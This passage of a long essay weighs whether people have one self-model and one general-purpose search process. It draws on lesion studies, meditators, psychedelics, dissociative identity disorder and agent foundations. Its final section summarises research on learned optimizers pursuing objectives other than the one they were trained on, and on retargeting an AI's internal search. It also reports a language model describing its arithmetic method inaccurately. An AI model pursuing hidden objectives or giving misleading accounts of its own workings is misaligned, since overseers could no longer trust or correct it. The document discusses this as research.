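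The network also behaves somewhat as a retargetable system should. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* cites evidence that its activity increases as people receive new task instructions. In the corresponding regions of monkeys' brains, neurons change what they respond to according to the information the current step requires. A neuron might respond to colour in one task and position in the next.

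Yet a brain region might be active during hard tasks because of effort or worry, rather than because it helps solve them. To find out whether the network is needed, researchers have to study people who have lost parts of it.

### What happens when it is damaged

In 2010 Woolgar, Parr and colleagues examined the same question in 80 patients with localised brain damage (*Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*). The amount of frontal or parietal damage predicted how much fluid intelligence a patient had lost, but the amount of temporal damage did not. This left open whether the lost tissue mattered because it belonged to the multiple-demand network or because it supported language.

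In 2018, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues returned to the same patients in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*. They mapped the multiple-demand network from scans of 63 healthy people and the language system from scans of 220. Each map showed the proportion of people in whom each point in the brain was active. The researchers laid each patient's lesion over the maps and added up the proportions it covered, so ten cubic centimetres of damage where 20% of people showed activity would count as two cubic centimetres of damage to the network.

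They then used each patient's age and reading test score to estimate how well the patient would have done on two sets of puzzles before the injury, and compared this estimate with the actual scores. The table gives the correlations. A negative figure means patients with more damage did worse.

| Patients and ability | Damage to the multiple-demand network | Damage to the language system |
|---|---|---|
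| Fluid intelligence, all 80 patients | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| Fluid intelligence, 44 patients with frontal damage | −0.26 | −0.09 |
| Fluid intelligence, 46 patients with left-hemisphere damage | −0.27 | 0.15 |
| Verbal fluency, allowing for fluid intelligence, 79 patients | 0.17 | −0.28 |

The last row rules out the explanation that puzzle solving is just more sensitive to brain damage of any kind. If it were, damage to the language system should have affected it too, and fluency should not have shown the reverse pattern. Researchers call it a double dissociation when each of two injuries harms a different ability, and this is better evidence of separate systems than one patient's spared ability.

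The effects are small, though. A correlation of −0.30 means that damage to the network accounts for about 9% of the variation between patients in fluid intelligence loss (0.30² = 0.09). The 2018 analysis also does not independently confirm the 2010 study, because both used the same patients.

These results challenge Dennett's suggestion that much of conscious thought consists of asking oneself questions in words. If people needed their language system to solve new problems, damage to it should have lowered their puzzle scores. But Woolgar and colleagues excluded patients with obvious aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, so they could not test the effects of severe loss. They cite other research in which people with severe aphasia could still think in complex ways. They also allow that language may help children develop such abilities, so Dennett could still be right that people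 acquire serial thinking by learning to talk.

Smith and colleagues measured how much damage each of their 32 patients had in the multiple-demand network and in the default mode network, a different set of regions that becomes active when people think about themselves. The correlation between multiple-demand damage and Culture Fair IQ was −0.53, or −0.39 without the nine patients who had taken part in the earlier research. The correlation between default-network damage and IQ was 0.21, which is not significant, and a harmful effect would have made it negative.

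The patients had lost about 8.4 cubic centimetres of each network on average, so smaller injuries alone do not explain why damage to the default network seemed harmless. Solving these puzzles seems not to depend heavily on that network. But nobody measured how well the patients could describe themselves, so the results cannot show whether self-related thought survives damage to the multiple-demand network.

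Damage to neither network predicted who would fail the hotel test or the other lifelike tasks. Smith and colleagues had suspected that the default network would matter in these tasks, because people have to keep a wider situation in mind, but four of the five correlations with default-network damage were between −0.13 and 0.13, and the fifth was −0.15. Injuries almost anywhere can disrupt everyday plans, so no single network stands out, and the researchers do not conclude that the two networks contribute nothing.

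A much larger study challenges the link between the multiple-demand network and fluid intelligence. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (2022), Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues gave 12 visual puzzles from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and to 165 healthy people. Patients with frontal damage did badly, especially those with damage on the right, while patients with damage elsewhere did as well as the healthy group. Scores did not depend on whether the multiple-demand network was damaged, or how extensively.

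Two features of the method weaken that negative result. Of the 176 patients with usable scans, 153 had some damage to the network, which left only 23 for comparison. Cipolotti and colleagues also measured the extent of damage as the percentage of a lesion that fell inside the network, not as the volume of network destroyed. A patient with a 4 cubic centimetre lesion entirely inside the network would score 100%, while a patient with a 40 cubic centimetre lesion half inside it would score 50%, despite having lost five times as much of the network.

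The two groups of researchers also disagree less about location than their conclusions suggest. The right frontal regions that Cipolotti and colleagues identified include the middle frontal gyrus and the precentral gyrus, the fold that contains the main motor area, and parts of both belong to the multiple-demand network. They found a weak contribution from the right parietal lobe as well. The dispute is mainly over whether the left hemisphere and the parietal regions matter as much as the right frontal ones. Both studies found that some regions matter more than others for solving unfamiliar puzzles, and neither found that these were the regions that store people's life stories.

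### Planning one's own future

The default mode network includes regions along the middle of the brain, such as the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex. It is named for being more active when people rest in the scanner than during many tasks. Smith and colleagues cite studies linking it to mind wandering and self-related thought. The obvious interpretation is that one network handles the self and another solves problems.

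Nathan Spreng and his colleagues complicated this picture in 2010. *Disrupted Intrinsic Connectivity among Default, Dorsal Attention, and Frontoparietal Control Networks* describes how they scanned healthy people who were either planning their own lives or working on the Tower of London, a planning puzzle related to the Tower of Hanoi. The default network was active when people planned their own lives, and a network for directing attention to the outside world was active during the puzzle. The frontoparietal control network, which overlaps with the multiple-demand network, was active in both.

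This is probably the best evidence from brain scans for claim B, that one search process serves all a person's tasks. A man planning his retirement and a man moving discs between pegs seem to use some of the same brain regions, even though only the first task is about himself. The default network would then supply the first man with information, such as what he enjoys and what he has saved.

Imagining a personal goal seems to activate this network particularly strongly. *From memory to prospection* describes an experiment in which participants imagined future events that were personal goals, such as getting married next summer, and others that were not, such as going to the zoo in two weeks. Imagining the personal goals produced more activity in the medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex. These goals may also have been more exciting and easier to picture, so the difference might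 not be due to their connection with the self.

The default network also responds to tasks that have nothing to do with the self. Konishi, McLaren and colleagues (2015, *Shaped by the Past*) tested the idea that the network lets stored information, rather than information from the surroundings, shape thinking. They asked people about the location of shapes that were either on the screen or from the previous trial. Activity in the medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex fell when the question was about shapes on the screen and rose when it was about shapes from the previous trial.

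Spreng's two tasks differ in this way too. The Tower of London displays all the pieces, but the facts a person needs to plan a retirement are not all on the screen. The default network might therefore have been active because the planners were relying on memory, not because they were planning their own futures. An experimenter could separate the two explanations with four tasks, in which people plan for themselves and for an acquaintance, both with all the relevant facts in front of them and from memory. If the network responded to memory and not to whose life it was, it would be a poor candidate for the location of a self-model.

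The two networks also work together in tasks that don't involve thinking about one's own future. In *Distant from input*, people made decisions about objects either from what they could see or from memory. Two regions on the right side of the brain, one in each network, became active together when people judged meaningful objects from memory. Activity in these regions also rose and fell together while people rested, which suggests that the regions regularly work together.

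The networks occupy different places, but that does not make them independent. In a visual puzzle, all the information needed is in view. Smith and colleagues' patients could therefore solve these puzzles about equally well whatever the damage to the default network, even if both networks normally work together on plans that depend on memory.

### One network, but how many searches?

If the multiple-demand network does contribute to solving almost every kind of new problem, it could do so by running one search or by providing something that several searches need. Woolgar and colleagues mapped the network by scanning participants while they remembered either four or eight locations in a grid of 12 squares. The task required no planning, so the map shows where activity increases as people hold more in mind. The network may therefore include a memory for subgoals that several searches share,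 much as the two visual searches of split-brain patients seem to share some attentional resources.

Two populations of neurons, one for arithmetic and one for spatial puzzles, could lie mixed together in the same part of the brain. Scans cannot easily rule this out, because each point in an fMRI image averages the activity of many thousands of neurons. A stroke that destroyed that part would destroy both populations.

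Baddeley and Duncan propose that the general system instead chooses goals. In their account, some candidate goals come from the surroundings. A woman who goes into the kitchen to make breakfast and finds that the cat has let a bird loose acquires a new, more urgent goal. Other candidates come from goals she already has, as when wanting eggs gives her the goal of getting out a pan. The system weighs all the candidates by importance, and the most important one directs what she does next.

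This would make the system something close to a central controller, but it needn't search for the solution itself. Once the system has selected the bird, a separate process for moving through space might work out how to corner it, and another how to keep the cat away. The same system would make the selection in all her tasks, even if different processes found the solutions.

These experiments did not test whether a new method learned on one kind of problem carries over to others. If it did, and damage to one region abolished the method for every kind of problem, a single search would explain this much better than a shared store of subgoals.

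None of this research measures whether the system is goal-neutral, as claim C requires. The experimenters set nearly all the goals, and few participants probably cared about tasks such as sorting a hotel's bills. Baddeley and Duncan's account gives some reason to doubt claim C, because a system that weighs goals by importance might take the person's other wants into account. Someone who wants to solve a chess problem might then neglect a tax return, in the same way that participants neglected the plus and minus signs while doing the rest of the reading task.

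Their task could be adapted to find out. Participants would earn a small sum for every correct letter they read after the sign. They would keep the money from half the trials, and the money from the other half would go to a stranger. The letters, the signs and the rule would stay the same. If people neglected the sign more often when the stranger stood to gain, the process might be the same in both halves, but it would not be goal-neutral.

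## When the felt self disappears or multiplies (2000 to the present)

Some meditators say they lost the feeling of being a separate person years ago and never regained it. People who take psychedelic drugs can lose it for minutes or hours, and people with dissociative identity disorder report several selves that take turns. If the felt self did a person's reasoning, people who lost it would be unable to plan or solve problems, and someone with four selves would have four reasoners, each with its own skills and typical mistakes.

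Claim B, that one search process serves all a person's tasks, could be true either way. If a woman without a felt self still reasons well, something other than a felt self must be doing her reasoning, and it could be one search process or several. But her case would weaken the usual reason for believing in a single reasoner, which is that people seem to feel one reasoning in them.

### Years without a self

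For *Clusters of Individuals Experiences form a Continuum of Persistent Non-Symbolic Experiences*, Martin (2020) interviewed 319 adults who said they had lived for at least a year in a state such as enlightenment or union with God. He found the earliest participants through books and public documents, then asked them to suggest others. To qualify, people had to belong to a community that supported their claims. The participants' average age was 54, and 78% of those who gave their sex were men. About 14% had never meditated. Martin met them in person, usually for 6 to 12 hours, and asked about their sense of self, thinking, emotions, perception and memory.

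Martin arranged the participants' accounts along a continuum of "locations". Most participants were at Location 1, where they felt calmer but still had an individual self. Far fewer were at Location 4, though he could not give exact numbers. They reported no individual self, no emotions and no thoughts about themselves. They also felt unable to act or make decisions, as if they were watching life unfold. Yet many of them did demanding work well. One was a doctoral student at a major university, another was a young professor with a promising career, and another was an executive who sat on several boards.

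Participants throughout the continuum said most of their thoughts had gone, and nearly always put the reduction at 80% to 95%. The missing thoughts were mainly about themselves. Participants could still think to solve problems, and generally believed they had become better at it. Many had worried about explaining the change to their co-workers, and were puzzled when a whole day passed and nobody noticed.

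The feeling of making decisions returned partway along the continuum. People at Location 2 said things like "there is no doer", but those at Location 3 felt able to decide again. Someone who moved from Location 2 through Location 3 to Location 4 would therefore regain the feeling and then lose it again. If decisions depended on the feeling, the person's competence should rise and fall with it. Martin describes no such pattern, but he did not test for one.

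Participants did seem to get worse at remembering appointments. They said they forgot them from Location 2 onwards, and severely by Location 4. Someone might collect a child from school every day and still miss a visit to the doctor. Martin saw their reminder lists on televisions, on doors and beside toilets. Shallice and Burgess's frontal patients had similar trouble, as they could form an intention but could not bring it back to mind without a prompt. Perhaps thoughts about oneself normally provide some of those prompts. However, the lists show only that participants expected to forget, and Martin did not compare the participants with other people in their fifties.

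Most of this evidence depends on what people said about themselves, which one of Martin's cases shows can be unreliable. A retired doctor at Location 2, whose father and sister had died within about a week of each other, told Martin that he felt deeply peaceful. His girlfriend, interviewed separately by another researcher at the same time, said he was sleeping badly, had a poor appetite and was much tenser than usual. Martin found the same mismatch in the two other participants he followed up because of stress. If people can miss signs like these, they could also be wrong about having become better at solving problems.

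Martin's recruitment method adds to the difficulty. Participants recommended others they thought qualified, and people whose loss of self left them unable to hold a job or sit through a long interview would have been less likely to take part. The successful professor shows that a person can report having no sense of agency and still work well, but not how often this happens.

Metzinger's book *The Elephant and the Blind* (2024) collects more than 500 reports of what he calls pure awareness from a survey of meditators in 57 countries. Some describe being awake and aware without any sense of being someone in particular. These reports bear on his theory that a brain can be conscious without producing a felt self. They are less useful for testing reasoning, because many of the episodes happen while a person sits quietly with little to work out.

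In the interview he published with colleagues in 2018, Metzinger himself had warned against trusting such reports too far. An experience can feel like a profound discovery without being one, and he suspected that people's descriptions of their innermost self always reflect the theories they hold. Martin's interviews give this suspicion some support. Buddhists often told him about spaciousness, while Christians spoke of union with God or Jesus.

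The interviews are moderate evidence against the view that reasoning requires a felt thinker. Their bearing on claim A, that a person has one self-representation, is harder to judge. People at Location 4 said their individual self had vanished and they struggled to recall their own lives, but when Martin asked about their lives, they recalled them about as well as the other participants did. Participants generally also kept their hobbies, mannerisms and politics. They seem to have kept a usable model of themselves but lost the feeling that usually goes with it.

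There is only slight evidence on claim C, that the search is goal-neutral. Participants thought their reasoning had improved because thoughts about themselves no longer crowded it out, which would make it more neutral. But many at Location 2 chose whatever path felt correct, even when it made no logical sense.

A better test may be possible, because Martin later brought about the change in other people with a four-month programme of meditation and positive psychology. Researchers could give unfamiliar planning problems to participants before and after such a programme, and to people on a waiting list.

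### The self as a way of binding information

Psychedelic drugs such as LSD and psilocybin can remove the sense of self within hours, without years of trying to lose it. Researchers call this ego dissolution. The term covers several experiences, and *Cross-validation of the ego dissolution scale* lists the loss of self-reflective thought, of the boundary between self and world, of the bodily self and of one's life story. In *Looking for the Self*, Millière (2017) adds that three classes of drugs can produce it, although they act on different brain receptors.

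In *Self unbound*, Letheby and Gerrans (2017) explain ego dissolution by comparing the self with an ordinary object. Different parts of the visual system process colour and shape, so the brain has to work out which colour belongs to which shape. This process, called binding, sometimes fails, and someone shown a green circle and a blue square may see a blue circle and a green square. In their account, the brain binds features by assuming there are objects that have them, and it makes sense of a person's sensations, feelings and memories in the same way, by assuming a single lasting self that has them all.

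This self-model also favours information that matters to the person. Letheby and Gerrans draw on research by Jie Sui and Glyn Humphreys, in which people remembered more of the words they had related to themselves, and more about how they had learned them. People also recognise their own face faster than a friend's or a stranger's, even when the photographs are upside down. They recognise a friend's face faster than a stranger's only when the photographs are upright.

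Sui and Humphreys thought that a fiction could not do so much. Letheby and Gerrans reply that a representation of a self is enough, whether or not the self exists. On their theory, psychedelics weaken this binding. Sights and feelings remain, often more intense than before, but they no longer seem to belong to anyone. The person also notices details they would normally ignore.

*Prefrontal contributions to the stability and variability of thought and conscious experience* describes a similar theory, in which the ego is a set of implicit beliefs that psychedelics relax.

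If Letheby and Gerrans are right, the self-model is a source of bias. They write that the mind "did not evolve to range impartially" over everything it could know, because it gives its resources to information that promises some reward. This counts against claim C, since problems that affect a person's own interests would get more attention than equally hard problems that don't. It also implies that ego dissolution should reduce the bias. An experimenter could test whether a low dose of a psychedelic shrinks the advantage people have in recognising their own face over a friend's, which would distinguish a loss of favouritism from a general slowing of recognition.

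Less favouritism would not necessarily improve reasoning. For example, a man who finds the grain of his desk as fascinating as his tax figures will probably not finish his tax return.

### What happens to reasoning under the drugs

Psychedelics impair some kinds of thinking. In a 2020 study, Thomas Pokorny and colleagues gave 25 healthy people 100 micrograms of LSD. The drug impaired their working memory and their ability to switch to a new rule, but not the quality of their decisions in a gambling task. These impairments disappeared when participants first took ketanserin, which blocks a serotonin receptor that LSD acts on. But ketanserin also blocks most of LSD's effects on experience, so the result cannot show whether losing the self caused the impairments or whether both came from LSD's action on that receptor.

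Dose creates a similar problem. Frederick Barrett and colleagues (2018) gave 20 people three different doses of psilocybin and found that higher doses had larger effects on working memory, memory for events, learning and visual perception. Higher doses also tend to cause more ego dissolution. So if people with less sense of self do worse at a puzzle, the cause may be the higher dose rather than the loss of self. At the doses that remove the self most completely, people may be unable to take a test or see no reason to.

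Comparing drugs that work in different ways could help show whether losing the felt self caused the impairments. If it did, two drugs that removed the felt self to the same degree should produce roughly the same impairments. Barrett's group also tested dextromethorphan, a cough medicine that acts as a hallucinogen at high doses. It impaired memory for events, the ability to hold back a response and executive control more than psilocybin did, while psilocybin impaired working memory more. These results do not settle the question because the researchers had not matched the drugs for ego dissolution, but a study that matched them could use the same tests.

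Letheby and Gerrans describe a study of regular users of ayahuasca, a South American psychedelic drink. Part of the posterior cingulate cortex, which belongs to the default mode network, was thinner in these users than in other people. The thinner it was, the higher they scored for "self-transcendence". The users did at least as well as the comparison group on tests of mental ability. This suggests that people can become less self-centred without losing their ability to reason. However, people harmed by the drink might have stopped taking it, and the users were not tested during ego dissolution.

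Brain scans have given inconsistent results about what happens during ego dissolution. Studies between 2012 and 2016 linked it to reduced activity or coordination in the default mode network, to changes in a network that detects what matters to a person, or to both. Letheby and Gerrans suggest that the default mode network supports the narrative self and the other network supports the bodily self, so the results may differ because people lost different aspects of the self.

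Joshua Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *Psilocybin desynchronizes the human brain*, scanned seven adults repeatedly before, during and after a high dose of psilocybin. The drug changed the coordination between brain regions more than three times as much as the stimulant methylphenidate did. The change was largest in the default mode network, and people with larger changes reported stronger experiences. The change was smaller while participants did a simple perceptual task, so scans of people at rest may exaggerate how disorganised their brains would be if they had a problem to solve.

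Since the drug affected most of the brain at once, these scans cannot show that one network runs both the self-model and the search.

### Does the self disappear completely?

Letheby and Gerrans believed that the self-model never breaks down entirely, but Letheby later argued that some drug experiences contain no self-consciousness. Day and Zahavi dispute this in *Psychedelic ego-dissolution* (2026). They analysed 411 written accounts of taking 5-MeO-DMT, an especially powerful psychedelic, nearly all from a public website. Of these, 223 (54%) featured ego dissolution.

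Many of the writers said they could not properly describe or remember what had happened. They also reported terror or bliss, which Day and Zahavi take as a sign that some minimal self-consciousness remained. In 69 reports they found what they call radically minimal self-consciousness, in which someone is still having the experience but no longer knows who they are. Zahavi has long held that every conscious experience includes a minimal self, so he was likely to find one here. But the reports are too vague for Letheby to rule one out easily.

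Day and Zahavi also object that *Self unbound* defines the self as a substance, as Metzinger does, and that this definition appeals mainly to people who want to deny that selves exist. They accept that the dispute is partly about words, since if "self" means only that the experience is given to someone, a state with no life story, body or location can still count as having a self.

Of the changes they counted, the loss of ownership or control of thoughts is the most relevant to claim B, but only about 2% of the reports mentioned it. One writer described negative thoughts that "weren't really 'my thoughts'" and said he had no ability to analyse them. Another said the experience had wiped out all rational thought. These people lost the felt self and their reasoning together, which we would expect if the felt self did the reasoning, but also if the drug disrupted both.

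Psychedelics therefore provide little evidence about claim B. They bear mainly on claim C, because researchers can use them to weaken the self-model for a few hours and see whether favouritism weakens too. *Consciousness in active inference* treats the self-model as an estimate of how well the organism is bringing about the outcomes it expects, and proposes that this estimate helps choose actions. If so, people who lose the self-model should become worse at choosing what to do. That is hard to reconcile with Martin's executive, unless he kept the estimate and lost only the feeling of being a self.

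### Several selves, one memory?

People with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, report two or more identities and gaps in memory that are too large to be ordinary forgetting. One identity often claims to know nothing about what another has done. If this were true, each identity would have its own store of memories and might reason from different information.

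Rafaële Huntjens and her colleagues tested these claims in a series of experiments. In one, patients learned a list of words, switched to an identity that reported no memory of the list, and learned a second list with different words from the same categories. When they tried to recall the second list, they also produced words from the first. Two hours later, the same identity recognised words from the first list. In another experiment, neutral words took on pleasant or unpleasant associations in one identity, and these associations affected the other identity's responses.

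Those tests used words the experimenters had chosen, so the amnesia might still have been real for personal memories. Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally therefore asked two identities of each patient for details such as their favourite food, best friend and primary school (*Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, 2012). One identity remembered a traumatic past. The other, which did not, also tried to answer for the first, and the researchers excluded a patient who did not report amnesia for these answers.

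Two weeks later, the amnesic identity memorised three new words, such as "pancakes" for favourite food. Words appeared one at a time, and the patient had 800 milliseconds to press "yes" for the three memorised words or "no" for any other. Most of the other words had no personal meaning, but some were the amnesic identity's own answers and some were the other identity's. People are slower to reject a word they recognise as personally important. If the amnesia were complete, the patient should have rejected the other identity's answers as quickly as the words with no personal meaning.

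The researchers compared nine patients with 27 healthy women and 23 amateur actors. The actors had watched a documentary about the disorder, invented two identities and practised switching between them for a week. The researchers told them to hide any sign that they recognised the other identity's details. The table gives the average time each group took to press "no", in milliseconds. The healthy women had no second identity, so they saw extra meaningless words instead.

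| Group | Meaningless words | Other identity's details | Own details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 461.5 | 487.4 | 491.1 |
| Healthy women | 448.8 | 451.9 | 480.4 |
| Actors | 470.7 | 496.5 | 525.1 |

The patients took about 26 milliseconds longer to reject the other identity's details than to reject meaningless words. If there were no real effect, a difference this large would appear in only about two of every hundred experiments. They were almost as slow with the other identity's details as with their own. So they recognised the details, even though a week earlier they had rated them as hardly more relevant to themselves than the meaningless words.

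With only nine patients, some of the comparisons were uncertain. The patients took 30 milliseconds longer over their own details than over meaningless words, but this difference was not statistically significant. A similar difference was significant in the larger group of healthy women.

The actors also slowed down by about 26 milliseconds, so the test could detect recognition but could not distinguish honest patients from people pretending. Huntjens and colleagues think the patients had convinced themselves that they did not know the details.

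Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, found some support for this. In their first experiment, which only 12 patients completed, each patient heard a story about feeding ducks in a park in one identity and a story about surfing the internet at home in another, or the reverse. After about 45 minutes, the patients said they could not recall the other identity's story. But when shown sentences on a screen, they recognised more of that story than people who had never heard it, and more than actors who had heard it and were feigning amnesia. If the patients had real amnesia, they should have responded like the people who had never heard the story, and if they were deliberately pretending, they should have responded like the actors. Marsh and colleagues conclude that the amnesia may be more a perceived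 impairment than an actual one.

### Trauma or suggestion?

Many clinicians believe that the disorder begins as a response to severe abuse in childhood. A child who cannot escape may come to treat the abuse as happening to somebody else, and that imagined person may later develop into an identity. Most patients report such abuse. In a 2012 review, Constance Dalenberg and colleagues found that dissociation remained related to trauma even after accounting for how prone people were to fantasy. Also in 2012, Simone Reinders and colleagues asked healthy people to act out two identities while listening to accounts of traumatic events. The actors' brain activity and bodily reactions did not match those of patients.

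Sceptics such as Nicholas Spanos and Scott Lilienfeld attribute the disorder mainly to suggestion and culture. They point out that diagnoses rose steeply after the book *Sybil* appeared in 1973, that a small number of clinicians made many of them, and that patients often showed no clear signs of separate identities until they began treatment. Defenders of the trauma theory reply that clinicians had previously missed the disorder because they were not looking for it. The actors are also an imperfect comparison, because a week of practice cannot reproduce what patients have experienced, which for Huntjens's patients included an average of almost nine years in treatment for the disorder.

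The two explanations can be combined. Abuse could leave someone with violent changes of mood and large gaps in their life story, and a therapist, a film or a belief in spirits could then provide the idea that these belong to different people. Steven Byrnes thinks suggestion makes multiple identities more likely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, he explains ego death and enlightenment, like multiple identities, as switches between rival self-models.

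The memory experiments count against one version of the trauma theory, in which the mind locks painful memories away from the other identities. They do not show that the abuse never happened, or that patients are lying. A patient might feel so strongly that a memory belongs to someone else that she experiences it as missing.

Whatever its cause, the disorder is fairly strong evidence that claim A is not true of everyone. These patients give several accounts of who they are, which affect what they report remembering and which details feel personal. A single underlying self-model could still produce all these accounts, as one actor can play several parts, but the patient would not experience it as one.

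The evidence on claim B is weaker. The identities share more memories than they admit, which fits one search serving several selves, but several searches could also draw on the same memories. It would help to know whether a way of solving the Tower of Hanoi, such as moving whole pyramids of discs, carries over from one identity to another. Patients might hold back a skill they believed they lacked, just as they denied knowing details they recognised. So an experimenter should also record how long patients pause before each move, because someone who plans in pyramids is likely to pause longest before starting to move a new pyramid, even if she chooses the wrong peg.

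## Self-models and general-purpose search in agent foundations (2019 to the present)

Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety that tries to define ideas such as "agent" and "goal" precisely, want to know whether a trained neural network has learned to search for ways to reach a goal. Engineers can train a network to do a task without knowing how it does it, so these researchers have a problem similar to that of psychologists, who have to infer how a person searches from pauses, mistakes and injuries. The question matters because a network that has learned a collection of habits will probably do something useless in an unfamiliar situation, while one that has learned to search may find an effective way to reach a goal that its engineers never intended. Some of these researchers use the human mind as an example.

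### Defining an optimizer by what happens inside it

In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019) gave the field its standard definition of an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything, although its designers did.

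Training a network is also a search, in which a program adjusts the network's connections until the network performs well. Hubinger and colleagues worried that this search might produce a network that runs its own search, with a different objective from the one used in training. They compared this with evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants but produced people who plan for many other things.

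By this definition, someone who has memorised the moves of the Tower of Hanoi is not searching. They would fail if asked for a different tower, so success with many different goals is better evidence of search than success with one. This evidence is still indirect, because the definition concerns the procedure the player uses internally.

### Housing for 13 people in two days

John Wentworth, who also wrote about the good regulator theorem, relied on this kind of evidence. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he proposed controlling an AI system by finding the search process inside it and giving that process a new goal. The proposal assumes that the system contains a search process whose goal can be changed. A commenter doubted this and expected that no one could do the same to an adult human, even with a full understanding of the person's brain and the ability to edit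 it.

Wentworth thought it would work, though the result would be very unlike a normal human. He gave the example of a colleague called Benito, who in about two years had built a prototype of an office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas, handled neighbours' complaints about a party and written moderation policies for a website. Benito probably didn't have a ready-made answer for each. Wentworth concluded that "there's clearly a retargetable search subprocess in there".

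Hume, Dennett and Metzinger weaken the case for a single reasoner by casting doubt on introspection, but Wentworth's argument starts from what a person gets done, so it doesn't depend on what it feels like to be Benito. The 13 people would still have somewhere to sleep even if Benito had an inaccurate self-model or felt no self at all.

### Searches within searches

Wentworth also gives a reason to expect a retargetable search. People usually solve large problems by splitting them into smaller ones, and a process that can be used for any goal can also be used for the subgoals.

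Suppose a traveller is planning a journey of 12 stages with three options at each stage. There are 3¹² = 531,441 possible journeys. If she knows she must pass through a certain town halfway, she can plan each half separately, which leaves only 2 × 3⁶ = 1,458 half-journeys to consider. If the halfway town could be any of ten, she has 14,580 half-journeys to consider, still less than 3% of the original number. But each half has its own start and destination, so her planning method has to work for different destinations. Such a retargetable search is therefore useful even to someone who only wants to make one journey.

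The critic then pointed out that something has to choose the goals. If Benito's search works on housing today and books tomorrow, whatever switches it between them might be the part that matters. Wentworth answered that he would change only the outermost goal. The search could still generate subgoals, such as finding a house with enough beds, but they would all serve the outermost goal. He thought a person whose outermost goal was permanently fixed would pursue it single-mindedly.

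Ordinary people don't behave like this, and Wentworth conceded that most of them "mostly just operate out of cache", meaning that they reuse stored answers. Someone who drives home by the usual route and cooks the usual dinner has hardly searched at all. Wentworth added that many people, if pressed, are unsure what to aim their search at. If Wentworth is right, claim B, that one search process handles all a person's tasks, must be narrowed to tasks for which the person has no stored answer, and these may take up a small part of the day.

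### Does varied behaviour show one search?

Benito's achievements are good evidence that people can pursue a wide range of goals, but weaker evidence that a single process does the searching. A removals firm could also house 13 people, ship books and deal with angry neighbours, perhaps using a different employee for each. Benito's brain could likewise use three separate methods to plan around space, time and other people's feelings. Most of his tasks would have needed all three, so even a detailed record of his work would not let us tell them apart.

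Hubinger and colleagues gave a reason to expect fewer searches. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a network that must handle many situations may need less machinery to search for a good response than to store one for each. By the same reasoning, one search that serves many goals could be simpler than a separate search for each. The argument is weaker for brains, because evolution usually modifies what already exists, so an animal that has long had separate systems for finding its way and for dealing with rivals may keep both.

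Wentworth's critic thought that most of the intelligence might lie outside the search. A machine that can perform 10¹⁵ calculations cannot examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It may compare ten plans, or a million, but its success then depends mainly on which plans it generates. If specialised processes suggest the plans and a general process only chooses among them, the searches are as hard to count as in Dennett's theory.

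Wentworth replied that efficient searches use heuristics, or shortcuts for deciding where to look first, rather than generating complete plans and testing them one by one. A general method can produce these heuristics. One such method is to ignore some of the problem's constraints and solve the easier version. In a maze, for example, if you ignore the walls, the shortest route to the exit is a straight line. If the exit is 30 metres east and 40 metres north, this line is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres long, so the real route must be at least 50 metres. You can calculate the straight-line distance to the exit from each junction and explore the most promising junctions first. If the exit moves, you only have to recalculate the distances.

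But some shortcuts are useful for only one goal. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics for recognising moves likely to win. If its goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, neither those heuristics nor its tables of solved endgames would help. It could still search, but it would probably play the new game much worse until it learned new heuristics.

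This is a problem for claim C, that the search works equally well whatever the goal. The commenter pointed out that people, too, can attempt almost anything but are much better at some things than others. Another participant answered that being general doesn't require being equally good at everything. That is a fair defence of claim B, but it gives up claim C. How far human reasoning falls short of neutrality then depends partly on whether people's shortcuts are more like the distance to the exit or Stockfish's tables.

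Researchers can inspect an artificial network to see how many processes are at work and compare them with the network's account of itself. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. To add 36 and 59, it used one route to estimate the total and another to work out that the last digit must be 5, then combined the results to get 95. But when asked how it had found the answer, its reply described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. It had probably learned this explanation from people's writing and its actual method from practice at predicting answers. A system's explanation can therefore give a single sequence of steps when the system used parallel routes. People who add on paper do carry the one, so this example does not show that human explanations are wrong in the same way.

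### Why people believe in an Active Self

Wentworth's argument does not explain why someone who plans would also feel that an inner "I" is doing the planning. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, offers an explanation in *The Active Self* (2024, revised 2026), part of his series *Intuitive Self-Models*.

Byrnes starts from the idea that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns to predict what will happen next. A rock in your hand soon stops surprising you. The flickering dots on an untuned television remain unpredictable, but you stop paying attention to them. A live mouse keeps surprising you and holds your attention. Byrnes thinks people respond by treating unpredictability as a property of the mouse itself, much as they treat funniness as a property of a joke. He calls this apparent property vitalistic force.

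Some things are unpredictable in detail but predictable in their results. If you watch a woman reach for her coffee, you can't foresee each movement of her fingers, but you can be fairly sure she will drink it. According to Byrnes, this pattern gives people their intuitive idea of wanting.

A child who has learned these concepts from people and animals can apply them to her own mind. She thinks of a biscuit, ideas about how to reach the tin come to her, and she soon has one. She could have predicted that she would get the biscuit, but not which ideas would come to her. So it seems to her that something inside her wants biscuits and causes the ideas. Byrnes calls this supposed cause the Active Self. It is narrower than the whole self, since someone who says "I feel bad that I lost my temper" is using "I" for a person whose temper is part of them.

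Byrnes thinks the Active Self is a concept the brain has learned, no more basic to how the brain works than the concept of a lithium-ion battery. He points out that people have not always placed it in the head; the Roman poet Lucretius located the mind in the middle of the chest. Byrnes also denies that the concept is veridical (that it corresponds to anything real). He accepts that the planning is real, as are the body and the memories that people include in their broader idea of themselves, but he denies that there is an inner source of decisions whose choices have no cause beyond itself.

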